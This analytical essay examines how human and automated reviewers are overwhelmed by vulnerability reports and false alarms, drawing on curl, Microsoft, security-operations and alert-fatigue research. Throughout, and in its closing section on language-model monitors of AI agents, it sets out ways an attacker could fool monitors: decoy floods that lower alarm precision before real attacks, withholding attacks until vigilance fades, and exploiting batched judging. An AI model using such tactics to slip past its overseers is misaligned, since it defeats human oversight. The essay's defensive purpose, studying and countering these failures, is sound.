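The fullest record comes from curl, a free data-transfer program with billions of installations. Its lead developer writes in *From suspicion to published curl CVE* (Stenberg, 2025) that the project received three or four security reports a week in September 2025. A team of seven handled them. Assessing a report took a few hours to several days and usually involved more than one person.

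| Period | Security reports to curl |
|---|---|
| September 2025 | 3–4 a week |
| May 2026 | More than 1 a day |
| July 2026 | Intake closed |
| First week of August 2026 | 7 |
| Several days in October 2026 | About 10 a day |

At first the problem was junk reports, which described functions that did not exist and crashes that had never happened. On 1 February 2026 curl ended its bug bounty. Stenberg wrote in *High-Quality Chaos* (2026) that by April the junk had almost gone and the share of reports that described real vulnerabilities had recovered to 15% or 16%, about the 2024 level. But reports were arriving at about twice the 2025 rate. In a May post quoted by Willison (2026), Stenberg put the rate at four to five times that of 2024.

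Better reports made reviewing harder. A reviewer can quickly close a report about an invented function. An accurate report about an odd combination of settings takes far longer, because the reviewer has to understand it and decide whether anyone could exploit it. Stenberg's slides for an October talk, *High volume AI vulnerability reports* (2026), state that "Higher quality reports take more time." A larger share of the reports in curl's queue was valid, but its maintainers were still overloaded.

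Stenberg wrote in his weekly email of 13 September 2026 that he had cleared the inbox that week and written up 13 confirmed vulnerabilities, but that another wave had then left half a dozen new reports to assess. By his email of 9 October, curl had 24 vulnerabilities waiting to be announced, its record for a single release.

Microsoft's queue shows the same pattern on a larger scale. The figures are second-hand, from *Needle problem?* (Ellis, 2026), which describes a conference talk by Joe Miller about running the queue. Submissions had risen tenfold to about 10,000 a month. The share with "nothing to fix" had peaked at 42% and then fallen to 24%. An engineer needed at least an hour to confirm that a reported problem did not exist.

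With 24% of its reports empty, Microsoft gets about 2,400 empty reports a month. Dismissing them would take at least 2,400 hours, or the full-time work of about 15 people. Before the surge, it received roughly 1,000 reports a month. Even if 42% of those had been empty, dismissing them would have taken about 420 hours at the same rate. So the time spent on empty reports probably rose at least fivefold, even though their share fell by nearly half from its peak.

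Microsoft's own account, *Strengthening secure software at global scale* (April 2026), is less specific. It mentions "thousands" of reports a year, which is consistent with the rate before the surge. It describes new automation to check the quality and severity of reports, with human developers still involved, but gives no figures for the backlog or the number of empty reports.

A similar overload followed the disclosure of serious flaws in PHP, a programming language behind many websites, in October 2026. The security company Armadin had to find out which published exploits (ready-made attacks on the flaws) threatened its customers. *The humans burning out on AI's cyber frontlines* (Sabin, 2026) reports that Armadin's team spent days sorting through hundreds of exploits, many of which did not work. The team had to do this even though it knew a surge was under way. A broken exploit takes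 up a defender's time much as a decoy does, even if its publisher believed it worked.

### Limits, reputations and deposits

The simplest remedy is to let fewer reports in. The Linux news site LWN lists the ways curl tried to discourage careless senders before it ended the bounty. A form asked senders whether they had used AI, which worked for three or four reports before people stopped admitting it. Bans failed because a banned sender could open a new account the next day. Public shaming worked better, but not well enough.

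The junk probably disappeared partly because AI tools improved, not only because the bounty ended. Microsoft's share of empty reports also fell, probably in part for the same reason, even though Microsoft kept paying researchers. Its payments reached a record $20 million in 2026, according to *Microsoft paid $20 million to security researchers in biggest-ever bug bounty payout* (Endicott, 2026).

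curl stopped accepting vulnerability reports for all of July 2026. Stenberg called this "possibly our best project decision in a long while" in *What the bliss taught us* (2026). The maintainers had feared a surge of reports when they reopened, but in his weekly email of 8 August he counted seven in the first week, one of them a real vulnerability. That is close to the rate in May, so few people seem to have saved up their reports.

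At one report a day, with 15% confirmed, the month-long closure would still have delayed or lost reports of about five real vulnerabilities. A fraud team couldn't stop reviewing cases for a month, because the attackers would know that nobody was looking.

Limits on each sender are less drastic. After a rise in AI-written code changes, curl stopped allowing any contributor to have more than two changes waiting for review, according to Stenberg's email of 24 October. This slows down enthusiasts who use one name but does nothing against an attacker who sends one attack from each of 10,000 accounts, since the only real limit there is the price of an account.

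Some programmes restrict researchers with a poor record or none. Ellis, who helped build the bug bounty company Bugcrowd, accepts entry limits as a temporary measure but calls them a "Band-Aid". A vulnerability is dangerous whoever finds it, and the important report may come from a newcomer. Filtering by reputation would also have done little to help curl in November 2026, when Anthropic sent it 45 vulnerability reports in one email, through a scanning service that curl had chosen to join.

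A refundable deposit makes senders pay for reports that turn out to be empty. Suppose a valid report earns R, an empty one forfeits a deposit d, and the sender thinks the report has a chance q of being valid. If sending costs nothing else, it is worthwhile when

d < qR / (1 − q)

With a $500 reward, someone whose reports are valid 1% of the time stops submitting once the deposit exceeds about $5, while someone whose reports are valid 15% of the time continues up to $88. A $10 deposit would therefore deter the first sender but not the second, and an attacker would pay $100,000 to send 10,000 decoys.

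Volunteers who report flaws to curl no longer get a reward, so if they had to pay a deposit, they could only lose money by reporting. Reviewers would still have to read each report to decide whether to refund the deposit. The operator of a monitor that watches customers can't charge them for being flagged, so it would have to collect the deposit when they sign up.

### Grouping and sorting

Grouping duplicate reports saves work without turning anyone away. Several people now send the curl project detailed reports of the same flaw because they run similar AI tools. If reviewers recognise the duplicates, they have to assess the flaw only once. Recognising them is harder than counting identical network alerts, since each report describes the flaw in different words. Grouping also doesn't reduce the work of assessing the many reports that describe different flaws.

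Since 26 October 2026, curl's reporters have filed low- and medium-severity problems in public and used the private channel only for high and critical ones. Stenberg wrote in *Do minor curl vulnerabilities in the open* (2026) that over 90% of submissions in recent years quickly turned out to be below high severity. He acknowledged that each report still takes as much work as before, but hoped that more people would share the work.

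The change gives attackers a little more time to exploit minor flaws before curl fixes them. It also relies on senders not to understate a problem, and Stenberg considered such understatement "basically unheard of". That assumption is safe for people who want credit for a serious discovery, but it would be a poor one for an attacker who wanted an important flag to end up in the slow queue.

Curl's maintainers can't just ignore the minor reports. In *ignore the slop* (2026), Stenberg argued that most are accurate and some describe real vulnerabilities, so ignoring them would leave users exposed. The sender can also appeal if the maintainers refuse to list a real vulnerability, and another body may then list it.

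### AI triage

Triage means deciding which reports or flags deserve attention and in what order. If AI can write reports in minutes, it may be able to check them in minutes too, but for now reviewing a report costs far more than producing one. Stenberg's October slides quote an example from the security company Contrast Security, in which an AI scan of a large program cost $315 and produced 3,560 findings. At half an hour each, reviewing them would cost about $128,000, or $36 per finding, compared with 9 cents to produce each one. Contrast sells security tools and so has an interest in the comparison, but even a five-minute review would cost about $6 per finding.

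Suppose the operator in the running example adds an AI triager that dismisses 90% of harmless flags but also 5% of flagged real attacks. On an ordinary day, reviewers then receive about 186 flags instead of 1,090, and 46% of them are real. Their spare capacity grows from 110 flags a day to more than 1,000. If the triager also dismisses 90% of decoys, an attacker needs more than 10,000 flagged decoys a day to fill the queue, up from 110. But the triager also wrongly dismisses four or five real attacks a day.

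Crude but real attacks are harder to handle. The triager recognises them as attacks and passes on about 8,550 of the 9,000 in the flood. A backlog of about 7,500 flags forms, though the reviewers now clear it in a little over a week instead of 81 days. To prevent the backlog, the triager would also have to judge which attacks matter most.

In curl's experience, AI systems have been weak at that kind of judgement. Stenberg (2026), in *curl on OSS-Scanner*, followed the 45 reports from Anthropic's scanner through the queue. The scanner had rated one as medium severity and 44 as low. The maintainers confirmed five as low-severity vulnerabilities. Another 36 were ordinary bugs, three were not bugs, and one had the problem backwards, so its proposed fix would have created the flaw it described.

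Of the scanner's 45 reports, 41 described a real problem, but only five described a vulnerability. Stenberg adds that curl had recently become stricter about what counts as a vulnerability, which lowers that count. Each report included a way to reproduce the problem, which used to be one of the hardest parts of a reporter's job. Many also included a proposed patch, though people usually had to write the fix.

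Finding and demonstrating a flaw had become easy, so the bottleneck moved to the maintainers, who still had to decide how serious each flaw was and then repair it. They worked "fiercely" to reach a first verdict on all 45, and Stenberg filed the reports over several days to ease the load on the team. Thirteen days after the email arrived, 11 of the reported bugs were still unfixed, and nobody had analysed a further 23 ordinary bugs from the same scan.

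This is evidence about AI that finds flaws, and a system built only to check other people's reports might do better. Microsoft provides more direct evidence, reporting on its Windows blog that automation helps it handle more potential vulnerabilities and review new ones faster. The fall in the share of empty reports from 42% to 24% does not measure how well the automation works, because senders' tools improved too. A useful test would give the automated triager a sample of reports that people had already judged and count how many real vulnerabilities it dismissed.

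An operator also has to decide how many real reports it can accept rejecting by mistake. Ellis explains that he and others built triage queues on the principle that a real vulnerability must never be rejected, since a false report wastes an hour but rejecting a real one leaves the flaw in place. That works while plausible but empty reports are rare. Once the queue is full, time spent on empty reports leaves less for real ones. A triager who tries never to reject a real report can then leave more real ones unread than a triager with a small error rate would dismiss.

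The flood of vulnerability reports may also shrink on its own. In a comment under Stenberg's April post, a contributor to HAProxy, which makes software for distributing web traffic, described the surge as a long backlog of bugs, some over ten years old. He expected fewer reports once developers had fixed them and begun checking new code with the same tools. That depends on the supply of old bugs being limited, whereas an attacker can keep making new decoys for as long as they are worthwhile.

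## Alert fatigue and how reviewers respond to mostly false alarms

Reviewers with alert fatigue respond to fewer alarms, respond later or check them less carefully, even when they have time for all of them. Fatigue differs from overload, in which so many decoys arrive that reviewers run out of time but still judge each alarm they open as well as before. Adding reviewers relieves overload but does little for fatigue, because the new reviewers soon learn that nearly every alarm is false.

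An attacker can cause alert fatigue without overloading reviewers. Suppose one type of alarm accounts for five of the 1,090 daily flags in the running example, and two of those are real attacks. The attacker sends 50 decoys a day that set off this alarm. Reviewers now get 1,140 flags, still below the 1,200 they can open, so no backlog forms. But the alarm's precision falls from 40% to less than 4%. Two weeks of this costs the attacker $105 at 15 cents per account, and by then reviewers have seen more than 700 false alarms of this type.

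False alarms from a single siren can have the same effect on people who have no other alerts to review. In Carnation, Washington, the warning siren for a nearby dam gave repeated false alarms. One resident told Nautilus that she no longer trusted it and would now wait to find out whether an alarm was real.

### Experiments on false alarms

In *Cry Wolf*, Breznitz (1984) studied the false alarm effect, his term for the damage that false alarms do to the credibility of later warnings. In his experiments, people waited for an electric shock while three warnings came one after another. They could protect themselves at any point during the three minutes they were given. Most of those who acted did so as soon as the first warning began, rather than waiting for the second or third. If reviewers behave the same way, a more urgent second alert may not get them to catch an attack they ignored the first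 time, though waiting for a shock is very different from reading a queue of flags.

Getty, Swets and colleagues (1995), in *System Operator Response to Warnings of Danger*, measured how quickly people responded to warnings during a tracking task. Bonuses and penalties encouraged both accurate tracking and fast responses. People responded quickly when precision was high and usually slowly when it was low. At middling precision, their response times formed two clusters, one fast and one slow.

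In the experiment reported in *Decision-making and response strategies in interaction with alarms* (Manzey, Gérard and Wiczorek, 2014), most responses were quick when precision was 39% or more, and most were slow at 25%, the lowest level tested. Precision in the running example is 8%, well below that level. If the attacker needs only a few minutes, a slow response is as bad as none.

Bliss (1993), in *The Cry-Wolf Phenomenon*, gave 138 students alarms that were true 25%, 50% or 75% of the time while they worked on other tasks. About 90% of the students answered alarms roughly as often as the alarms were true, which is called probability matching. The other 10% answered either all alarms or none. More urgent alarms and harder tasks changed response rates only modestly. A 1995 article by Bliss, Gilson and Deaton reports the same pattern.

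### What matching does to detection

Suppose the reviewers in the running example match. They answer 8.3% of their 1,090 flags, or about 90, and ignore the rest. If they can't tell real flags from false ones beforehand, they answer only about 7 of the 90 real ones. The monitor still detects 90% of attacks, but the monitor and its reviewers together stop about 7%. In general,

share of attacks stopped = detection rate × precision

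so the attack rate now affects the detection of every single attack.

| Attacks a day | Real flags | Precision | Attacks stopped if reviewers answer every flag | Attacks stopped if reviewers match |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 9 | 0.9% | 9 | 0.1 |
| 50 | 45 | 4.3% | 45 | 2 |
| 100 | 90 | 8.3% | 90 | 7 |
| 1,000 | 900 | 47% | 900 | 427 |

When attacks are rare, halving the number of attacks cuts the number stopped to about a quarter of what it was, because the monitor flags half as many attacks and reviewers are half as likely to act on each of those flags.

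Matching doesn't make reviewing more efficient either. Reviewers who answer 90 flags at random need about 12 checks for each attack they stop, the same as reviewers who answer all 1,090. They should answer every flag if stopping an attack is worth the effort of more than about 12 checks, and none if it is worth less.

These figures assume that people keep the same habit when precision is far below the 25% that Bliss tested. Manzey and colleagues came closer to that range in four experiments with 256 people in all. Participants worked in a simulated chemical plant, where an alarm marked faulty containers while they did other tasks. In every condition, the alarm caught 80% of faults and wrongly flagged 40% of good containers. The researchers created a pure prior shift by changing only how common faults were, which gave the alarm a precision of 10%, 30%, 50%, 70% or 90%.

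In the first experiment, 56 students had to respond to or ignore each alarm without being able to check it. By the second half, students whose alarms were right 10% of the time responded to about 16% of them, while those whose alarms were right 70% or 90% of the time responded to nearly all. Many individuals did not match their response rate to how often their alarms were right, although the averages looked as if they had. Of the 35 students whose alarms were right half the time or less, 16 ignored more than 90% of alarms, 16 responded to some and ignored others, and three responded to nearly all.

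A team of reviewers with an average response rate of 16% may consist of a few people who answer nearly every alert and a majority who answer almost none. In that case, an attack's chance of being caught depends largely on which reviewer gets the alert.

### When people can check an alarm

Reviewers at a bank or an AI company can usually look at the evidence before they decide. Manzey and colleagues added this option in their second experiment, with 80 new participants. A check took about eight seconds, was always accurate, and kept the participant from doing other work during that time.

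The change almost eliminated the cry-wolf effect. Even at 10% precision, participants checked most alarms, and nobody ignored more than 90% of them. Participants made the right decision on 98% of these alarms, compared with 82% at 70% precision, where they more often trusted the alarm without checking. But checking took time from the other task. In the three groups with the lowest precision, participants completed about 61 orders for chemicals, compared with about 75 in similar groups in the first experiment.

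Making a check almost twice as long changed little, but adding a third task had a larger effect. At 10% precision, people with the extra task ignored most alarms, and three of the 12 ignored more than 90%. Overload and fatigue are different failures, but extra work can cause fatigue in people who would otherwise have checked the alarms. An attacker could therefore combine a modest flood with a long run of false alarms.

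Security reviewers are probably worse off than the students in the second experiment. Their checks can take hours and still leave doubt, and they do the job for years rather than half an hour. But checking alarms is their main task, and they have more at stake than a bonus of a few euros.

### Evidence from outside the laboratory

Hospitals and control towers also depend on people who respond to frequent alarms. Wickens, Rice and colleagues (2009), in *False alerts in air traffic control conflict alerting system*, note that false alarms cause cry-wolf behaviour in health care and that some accounts of aircraft collisions cite the same effect as a partial cause. Nurses, like fraud reviewers, hear many alarms and have other work to do, but attackers, unlike patients, can plan around the habits of the people responding.

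Evidence from public warnings is mixed. PR Newswire's *Bad Weather Warnings Most Effective If Probability Included, New Research Suggests* describes LeClerc and Joslyn's test of a decision aid that advised people whether to salt roads against ice. People followed the advice less often and trusted it less when 38 of 56 recommendations to salt were false alarms than when 29 of 45 were. The effect was moderate, and precision differed by only about four percentage points (32% versus 36%).

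But Lim, Liu and Egnoto (2019), in *Cry Wolf Effect*, found that a county's actual false alarm rate for tornado warnings did not predict whether its residents took shelter in the southeastern United States. Residents overestimated the warnings' accuracy, and their estimates did not correlate with the real rate in their county. This may explain the result, since people can't react to a false alarm rate they haven't noticed. A reviewer who opens hundreds of flags a week will notice it much sooner than a resident who hears a few tornado warnings a year.

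The closest evidence comes from security operations centres, the teams that watch an organisation's computers and networks for attacks. *99% False Positives* (Alahmadi, Axon and Martinovic, 2022) surveyed 20 people who work in such centres and interviewed 21 from seven centres. In the survey, 14 of the 20 agreed that their tools often raise false alarms, and two disagreed. The title comes from a lead analyst who put the share of false alarms at 99% and added that "we still have to look at them". One survey respondent estimated finding a real threat in one of every 100 alerts investigated, while another estimated 50 in every 200.

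Most of the 99% were what one analyst called benign triggers, where the alarm correctly detects what it was written to detect but the activity is legitimate. One company sells a piece of furniture with "drop table" in its name, which is also a command for deleting part of a database. Each sale sets off the alarm for SQL injection, an attack that slips database commands into a website. The analysts can't turn the alarm off because the website could face a real attack of this kind.

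This distinction may explain why the people interviewed for *Matched and Mismatched SOCs* (Kokulu, Soneji and colleagues, 2019) did not consider false positives a major problem. An analyst who counts only the detector's own mistakes will count far fewer false positives. The distinction makes little difference to fatigue, because the analyst finds no attack either way. Benign triggers are useful to an attacker because the victim's own business produces the false alarms. Anyone who learned about the furniture could attack the database on a busy sales day, or place a few orders first.

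Alahmadi and colleagues also describe the 2013 theft of card data from the US retailer Target. A new detection tool raised an alarm about the thieves' malware. Analysts in Bangalore passed the alarm to the security centre in Minneapolis, which did nothing. The tool could have deleted the malware automatically, but Target's staff had switched that function off. Alahmadi and colleagues suggest that false alarms had made the staff sceptical. This is plausible, but we can't tell from one case why the staff ignored the alarm.

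When most alarms are false, some analysts pass on too many of them. Centres that work for outside customers may be fined or look incompetent if they miss an attack, so their analysts report even doubtful alarms. The customers then receive the false alarms and have the same reason as the analysts to stop reading them.

The sample was small, mostly from the security industry, and not random, so these interviews show how fatigue can arise but not how common it is. They also record what analysts said about their work, which may differ from what they do.

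In *Can SOC Operators Explain their Decisions while Triaging Alarms*, Moosmann, Pekaric and Apruzzese (2026) showed 12 employees of one security operations centre real alarms from that centre and asked whether each one indicated a real problem. The answers were correct in 83% of cases, but the employees could rarely give a correct reason. If the reviewers in the running example were right about 83% of both real and false flags, they would confirm 75 of the 90 real attacks and wrongly confirm about 170 harmless sessions. Of the cases they passed on, 30% would be real, compared with 8% of the original flags. However, the test measured how well people judge an alarm when a researcher asks them to look at it, so it doesn't show whether they would still look as carefully after a thousand alarms.

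Precision in practice can be far lower than in any of the experiments. Slides by Yang (2024) report 115 million alerts at the US National Center for Supercomputing Applications from 2018 to 2022, but only 227 confirmed attacks from 2002 to 2022. Averaged per year, that is roughly one confirmed attack for every two million alerts. This ratio understates precision because one attack can set off many alerts, but no analyst could read the average of 63,000 alerts that arrived each day.

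Vendors' surveys are weak evidence about alert fatigue. *AI Threats and Alert Fatigue Challenge Cybersecurity Teams* (Maundrill, 2026) reports a survey that the security company Filigran ran at a trade show, in which 26% of 168 respondents named false positives and low-priority alerts as their biggest waste of time. Security Magazine reports a 2022 industry survey in which 62% said that alert fatigue had contributed to staff turnover. Companies that sell products to reduce alert fatigue benefit from such figures, visitors to a trade show are not a random sample, and neither survey measured whether anyone responded to fewer alarms.

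### Is it rational to ignore the alarms?

If nearly all alarms are false, ignoring them may be the right decision. Getty and colleagues judged their participants' strategies "essentially optimal" for the bonuses and penalties offered. Manzey and colleagues make the same point about alarms that nobody can check. If fewer than half of these alarms are true, a person who ignores them all makes fewer mistakes than one who responds to some, so ignoring them is the better choice as long as a miss is no worse than a false alarm.

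In security, missing an attack is usually much worse than checking a false alarm, which lowers the precision an alarm needs to be worth checking. If stopping one attack is worth 20 checks, reviewers should check alarms only if their precision is above 5%. Alert fatigue, in the sense of ignoring alarms below that cut-off, is a sensible adjustment to experience rather than tiredness or carelessness, as long as precision stays the same.

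An attacker can exploit the way reviewers adjust to an alarm's precision. In the earlier example, the alarm raises five flags a day and stopping an attack is worth 20 checks, so checking flags is worthwhile only when precision is above 5%. At 40% precision, reviewers rightly check them. If the attacker then adds 50 decoys a day for two weeks, precision falls to 3.6% and reviewers rightly stop. The next day, the attacker replaces the decoys with 50 real attacks, all of which set off the alarm. The reviewers see 55 flags, the same number as the day before. Given the alarm's recent precision, it is rational to ignore them, but 52 are now real, so attacks that the monitor flagged get through.

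Reviewers who stop opening flags also can't correct their estimate of the alarm's precision, because they can learn it only by opening flags. Precision could rise from 4% to 95%, and they wouldn't know until the damage appeared somewhere else.

The remedy is for reviewers to keep opening a few randomly chosen flags of every type, including those that seem worthless. If they opened five a day from this alarm, they would find a real attack about once every five or six days during the decoy period. On the day of the switch, only three of the 55 flags are false, so any five would include at least two real attacks. Sampling protects much less against an attacker who needs only one success. If one real attack replaces one decoy, a sample of five has a 9% chance of including it.

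People also depart from the rational rule in ways that sometimes protect them. The students in Manzey's experiments checked alarms with 10% precision far more readily than the payoffs justified, apparently because they minded a miss more than a false alarm. In *Preferences for Warning Signal Quality*, Ugarov, Gaduh and McGee (2026) found a related error: when the danger was rare, people offered too much for a warning signal because they did not allow enough for the cost of false positives. They seemed to treat false positives and misses alike. An operator who does the same will overpay for a monitor that raises too many false alarms, which its reviewers will then have to handle.

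Another option is to take the decision away from the individual. Manzey and colleagues recommend requiring people to respond to every alarm where a miss would be disastrous, citing airline pilots, who must follow their collision-avoidance system's alerts. Many security centres have written procedures called playbooks, but Kersten (2023) warns that these can be out of date, or so rigid that junior analysts follow them without thinking. Requiring reviewers to open every flag also works only while there are enough of them, and it doesn't ensure that they read carefully.

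### Graded alarms and explanations

A graded alarm indicates how likely it is to be real, so that reviewers don't learn to distrust all alarms equally. Suppose the monitor in the running example marks 100 of its 1,090 flags as "likely", and 60 of these are real. The other 990 flags, marked "possible", include the remaining 30 real ones. Reviewers who match their response rate to the share of flags that are real would answer 60% of the first group and 3% of the second. They would still answer about 90 flags a day, but would stop about 37 attacks instead of 7.

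Trials support grading alerts by likelihood. Manzey and colleagues cite earlier work by two of them in which graded alarms significantly improved decisions when people had no other information, and LeClerc and Joslyn found weather warnings most effective when they included a probability. Neither study involved an opponent who could see the grades. If an attacker can keep an attack in the "possible" group, reviewers will answer only 3% of the flags there, a smaller share than before the operator introduced grades. Decoys marked "likely" would reduce reviewers' trust in that group too. Reviewing random samples from both groups would limit the damage.

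Raising the threshold also reduces false alarms, but it causes more misses. *Dual-Task Performance Consequences of Imperfect Alerting*, a study of cockpit warnings, found that this can do more harm than good. A system with four false alarms for every miss improved both accuracy and performance on a second, simultaneous task, while systems that tended to miss dangers appeared to hurt performance.

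Explanations might help reviewers dismiss false alarms faster and trust real ones more. Analysts told Alahmadi and colleagues that they have little respect for a tool that gives a one-sentence description and doesn't show its reasoning. The researchers recommend alarms that include an explanation and context, such as a customer's working hours. That context would have prevented one false alarm about a lack of traffic on a Friday in Dubai. They based this recommendation on interviews and did not test it. Breznitz had earlier devoted a chapter of his book to explaining afterwards why an alarm was false.

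Giving reviewers the evidence itself has the best experimental support. In Manzey's second experiment, being able to check the underlying data within seconds was enough to keep participants from ignoring the alarm, even though it came with no explanation. An operator could attach the relevant messages or transactions to each flag so that a check takes seconds rather than an hour. However, the attacker writes part of that evidence and may be able to make an attack look like another benign trigger. One of Alahmadi's interviewees also pointed out that encryption can leave the analyst with no readable text to check an alarm against.

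## Withholding attacks until the monitor weakens

Starving a monitor means holding attacks back until the monitor, its data or its staff lose readiness, and then attacking. It can work through several channels. People who search for something rare tend to miss it when it finally appears. An organisation that has seen few attacks may cut its review team or raise its threshold. Managers may also read a clean record as proof that nobody is planning an attack. (A detector that retrains on quiet traffic can weaken too.)

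Withholding attacks can work even on reviewers without alert fatigue. They may open every flag and still overlook an attack because none of the last few hundred flags contained one.

### Why people miss rare targets

In 2005 the psychologist Jeremy Wolfe and two colleagues had people search images for targets in an artificial baggage-screening task. People missed 7% of the targets when half of the images contained one, and 30% when only 1% did, according to Kunar, Moronfolu and Jagota (2025), in *Intrinsic motivation and false feedback reduce the low prevalence effect*. Psychologists call this increase in misses the low-prevalence effect, where prevalence means the base rate of targets.

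Wolfe and Van Wert later explained that people miss more targets when targets are rare because they give up searching sooner and want more evidence before they call something a target.

Requiring more evidence when attacks are rare is partly sensible. In the earlier example, scores follow two bell curves, with an average of 0 for harmless items and 3 for attacks. If misses and false alarms are equally bad, the best threshold is 1.5 when half of the items are attacks, and it misses 6.7% of them. When 1% are attacks, the best threshold rises to 3.03 and misses 51% of them. Wolfe's searchers also raised their thresholds when targets were rare, but by less.

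This is the wrong adjustment for security work. If a miss is 100 times as bad as a false alarm, the best threshold at an attack rate of 1% is back at 1.5, so the operator wants reviewers to search as if half the items were attacks.

*The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect* (Caruso, Fox and colleagues, 2026) combines 62 comparisons from 29 publications. Each compared a condition where targets appeared in 1% to 30% of trials with one where they appeared in 40% to 60%. The researchers measured sensitivity, which is how well people can tell targets from everything else, separately from the criterion, which is how much evidence people need before they report a target.

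When targets were rare, people's criterion for flagging a target became stricter by an average of 1.80 standard deviations (95% confidence interval 1.46 to 2.14). Their sensitivity did not change reliably, so they stayed on the same ROC curve and moved towards the end where they flag less. A human reviewer therefore behaves like an automatic monitor whose threshold rises, without anyone deciding to raise it, as attacks become rarer.

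Professional searchers shifted about as much as novices. The shift was larger when the two conditions differed more in prevalence and when people learned after every trial whether they had been right. This feedback added about 0.97 standard deviations to the shift, though the estimate is imprecise (0.08 to 1.86). When targets are rare, nearly all the feedback confirms that no target was present, so people learn not to expect one.

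The average may be too high. Smaller studies reported larger effects, which can happen when unremarkable results go unpublished, though Caruso and colleagues think real differences between the studies are more likely the reason. Fewer than half of the roughly 140 eligible comparisons had usable data. Most of the low-prevalence conditions had targets in 2% to 5% of trials, and few went below 1%, so the result is a poor guide for someone who inspects raw traffic with one attack in 10,000 sessions.

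It is a better guide to someone who reviews flags. In the running example, the share of flags that correspond to real attacks falls from 8.3% to 0.9% when the gang behind 90 of the 100 daily attacks withholds them.

Adding more reviewers per case may not help. *Managing Cognitive Bias in Human Labeling Operations for Rare-Event AI* (2026) reports that labelers missed more targets when targets were rare, and that pooling their judgements did not fix this. In one condition with 10% targets, individuals missed more than half of them, and extra judgements did not reduce the misses. A majority vote can even increase misses when each reviewer misses most attacks. If five reviewers each miss 60% of attacks independently, their majority misses 68%. Acting on a flag whenever any one of the five confirms it would miss only 8%, but it would also include the false alarms of all five.

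### When people widen the category instead

Rarity can also have the opposite effect, making people apply a category more broadly. Levari and colleagues (2018) showed people dots that ranged from blue to purple and asked them which were blue. According to *When experience does not promote expertise*, people became more likely to call purple dots blue once blue dots became infrequent. Levari calls this prevalence-induced concept change. A reviewer who did the same would begin to treat borderline activity as an attack, so an attacker who had withheld attacks would return to a more suspicious reviewer.

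Whether people become stricter or looser about a rare category seems to depend on feedback. Caruso and colleagues describe an experiment by Lyu and others in which people sorting ambiguous items became stricter about what counted as the rare category when they got feedback, and looser when they didn't. One explanation is that people without feedback notice how often they answer "no" and start to doubt their idea of the target.

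Concept change also varies by task, appearing most clearly when people judge items one at a time along a scale with no sharp boundary. When people looked for road hazards or cancerous blood cells without feedback, the stricter criterion disappeared, but they did not reliably adopt a looser one. *‘Concept creep’ in perceptions of mental illness* found only small effects on what people count as mental illness, even though that category has very blurred edges.

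Experience may also affect how people respond to rare targets. In *Hip fracture or not?*, experts became less willing to report a fracture when fractures were rare, while novices became more willing. The difference between the groups was only just statistically significant, so the finding needs to be replicated.

These results suggest that a quiet period will affect review teams differently. A fraud analyst who soon learns whether each payment was genuine is likely to become too lenient. A moderator who judges a vague category such as "suspicious request", and seldom learns whether the verdict was right, may become too severe with ordinary users. An attacker gains directly only from the analyst's leniency, but the moderator's extra false alarms take up review time.

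### Inserting known test targets

An operator can keep targets from becoming rare by adding fake ones. Airports in many countries do this with threat image projection, which inserts a fictitious gun or bomb into the X-ray image of a real bag. A screener who reports it learns at once that it was a test. Airports use the results to train screeners and to find those whose detection has slipped. *Using Eye Movements to Understand how Security Screeners Search for Threats* (Donnelly, Muhl-Richardson and colleagues, 2019) cites one study of working screeners in which 4% of bags carried such an image, which is still rare but far more common than real guns and bombs.

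The best laboratory test of the principle is *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials* (Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues, 2026). Students looked for a letter T among Ls in 250 displays, 10% of which contained one. Adding 50 displays that always had a T, with feedback after each, raised the share of Ts they found in the original 250. Spreading the extra displays through the session worked as well as putting them in one block.

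The second experiment had two targets, a T and an O, and varied how many of the tests used each. The benefit grew with a target's share of the tests, and there was no benefit for a target that never appeared in one. Eye tracking in a third experiment suggested that this was because the tests drew people's eyes towards shapes that resembled the tested target.

A fourth experiment compared tests with and without feedback. Both versions helped people find the target used in most tests, so the main benefit seems to come from making targets feel more common. Becker and colleagues still recommend feedback, because without it people missed about 30% of the test targets, and the targets they missed couldn't change their expectations.

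Older work also suggests that inserted targets must resemble the real ones to improve detection. Chen and Howe (2016), in *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols*, describe an earlier experiment in which a water bottle that appeared in 44% of trials did not improve detection of a gun that appeared in 1%. They also note that the effect of a burst of targets fades within a few dozen trials, so an operator has to keep inserting them.

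Chen and Howe's own experiments were less encouraging. They compared two readers per image, the usual practice in Australian breast screening, with a single reader who spent the time saved on images with known targets. The single readers found more targets, but in the more realistic experiment they also raised more false alarms, and their sensitivity (how well they told targets from non-targets) was about the same. Chen and Howe decided not to recommend a clinical trial, though each experiment had only seven pairs of readers. Even without better sensitivity, making readers more willing to report targets is still useful where misses do much more harm than false alarms, because it reverses the reluctance that rare targets caused.

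In the running example, when the gang holds back 90 attacks, 81 real flags disappear from the queue. The operator can replace them with 81 test flags without exceeding the usual workload of 1,090 flags, which also restores the usual 8.3% share of attacks. But the gang can spend the quiet period preparing an attack that looks like none of the tests. Baggage screening has the same problem, since threats vary so much that frequent tests of every kind may be impractical. Broader tests might help if people can learn to look for "weapons" in general, which Becker and colleagues leave as an open question.

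Operators can also change what reviewers believe about their own errors. Kunar and colleagues falsely told some participants that they were missing about 40% of cancers in a set of mammograms, while most people missed 20%. Those participants then missed fewer cancers and raised more false alarms. When the false feedback covered both kinds of error, misses did not fall and false alarms still rose. Stressing the medical importance of the task also reduced misses, and operators can do this without lying to staff.

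### Do AI monitors miss rare attacks?

No published study seems to have tested whether a language model that monitors AI agents becomes worse at catching attacks when it sees fewer of them. The nearest evidence concerns harmful sentences within a single prompt. In *Evaluating the Sensitivity of LLMs to Harmful Contents in Long Input*, Ghorbanpour and Fraser (2025) gave three small open models numbered lists of sentences and asked which were toxic, offensive or hateful. When harmful sentences made up 5% of the prompt instead of half, the models flagged a smaller share of both the harmful and the harmless sentences.

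This seems to resemble the change in criterion seen in humans. The models' estimate of how many sentences were harmful stayed close to the truth, but they often picked the wrong ones. Recall also fell when the researchers kept the number of harmful sentences fixed and added harmless ones, though this made the prompts longer as well as making harmful sentences rarer. The models had 7 or 8 billion parameters and are much weaker than current monitors. The prompts were random collections of social-media sentences rather than records of an agent's work.

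A monitor that judges each session in a fresh context is unaffected by earlier sessions, so an attacker can't shift its judgments by withholding attacks. The risk returns if the operator puts many sessions into one prompt to save money. Xie and Alanwar (2026), in *Judged in Company*, had models with 4 to 9 billion parameters judge comments and student answers in batches of 25. Reshuffling the same items into different batches changed 11% to 22% of decisions. For models with 14 to 32 billion parameters, it changed 6% to 15%. The ranking of the items hardly changed, so an operator who checked only the area under the ROC curve would miss the changed decisions.

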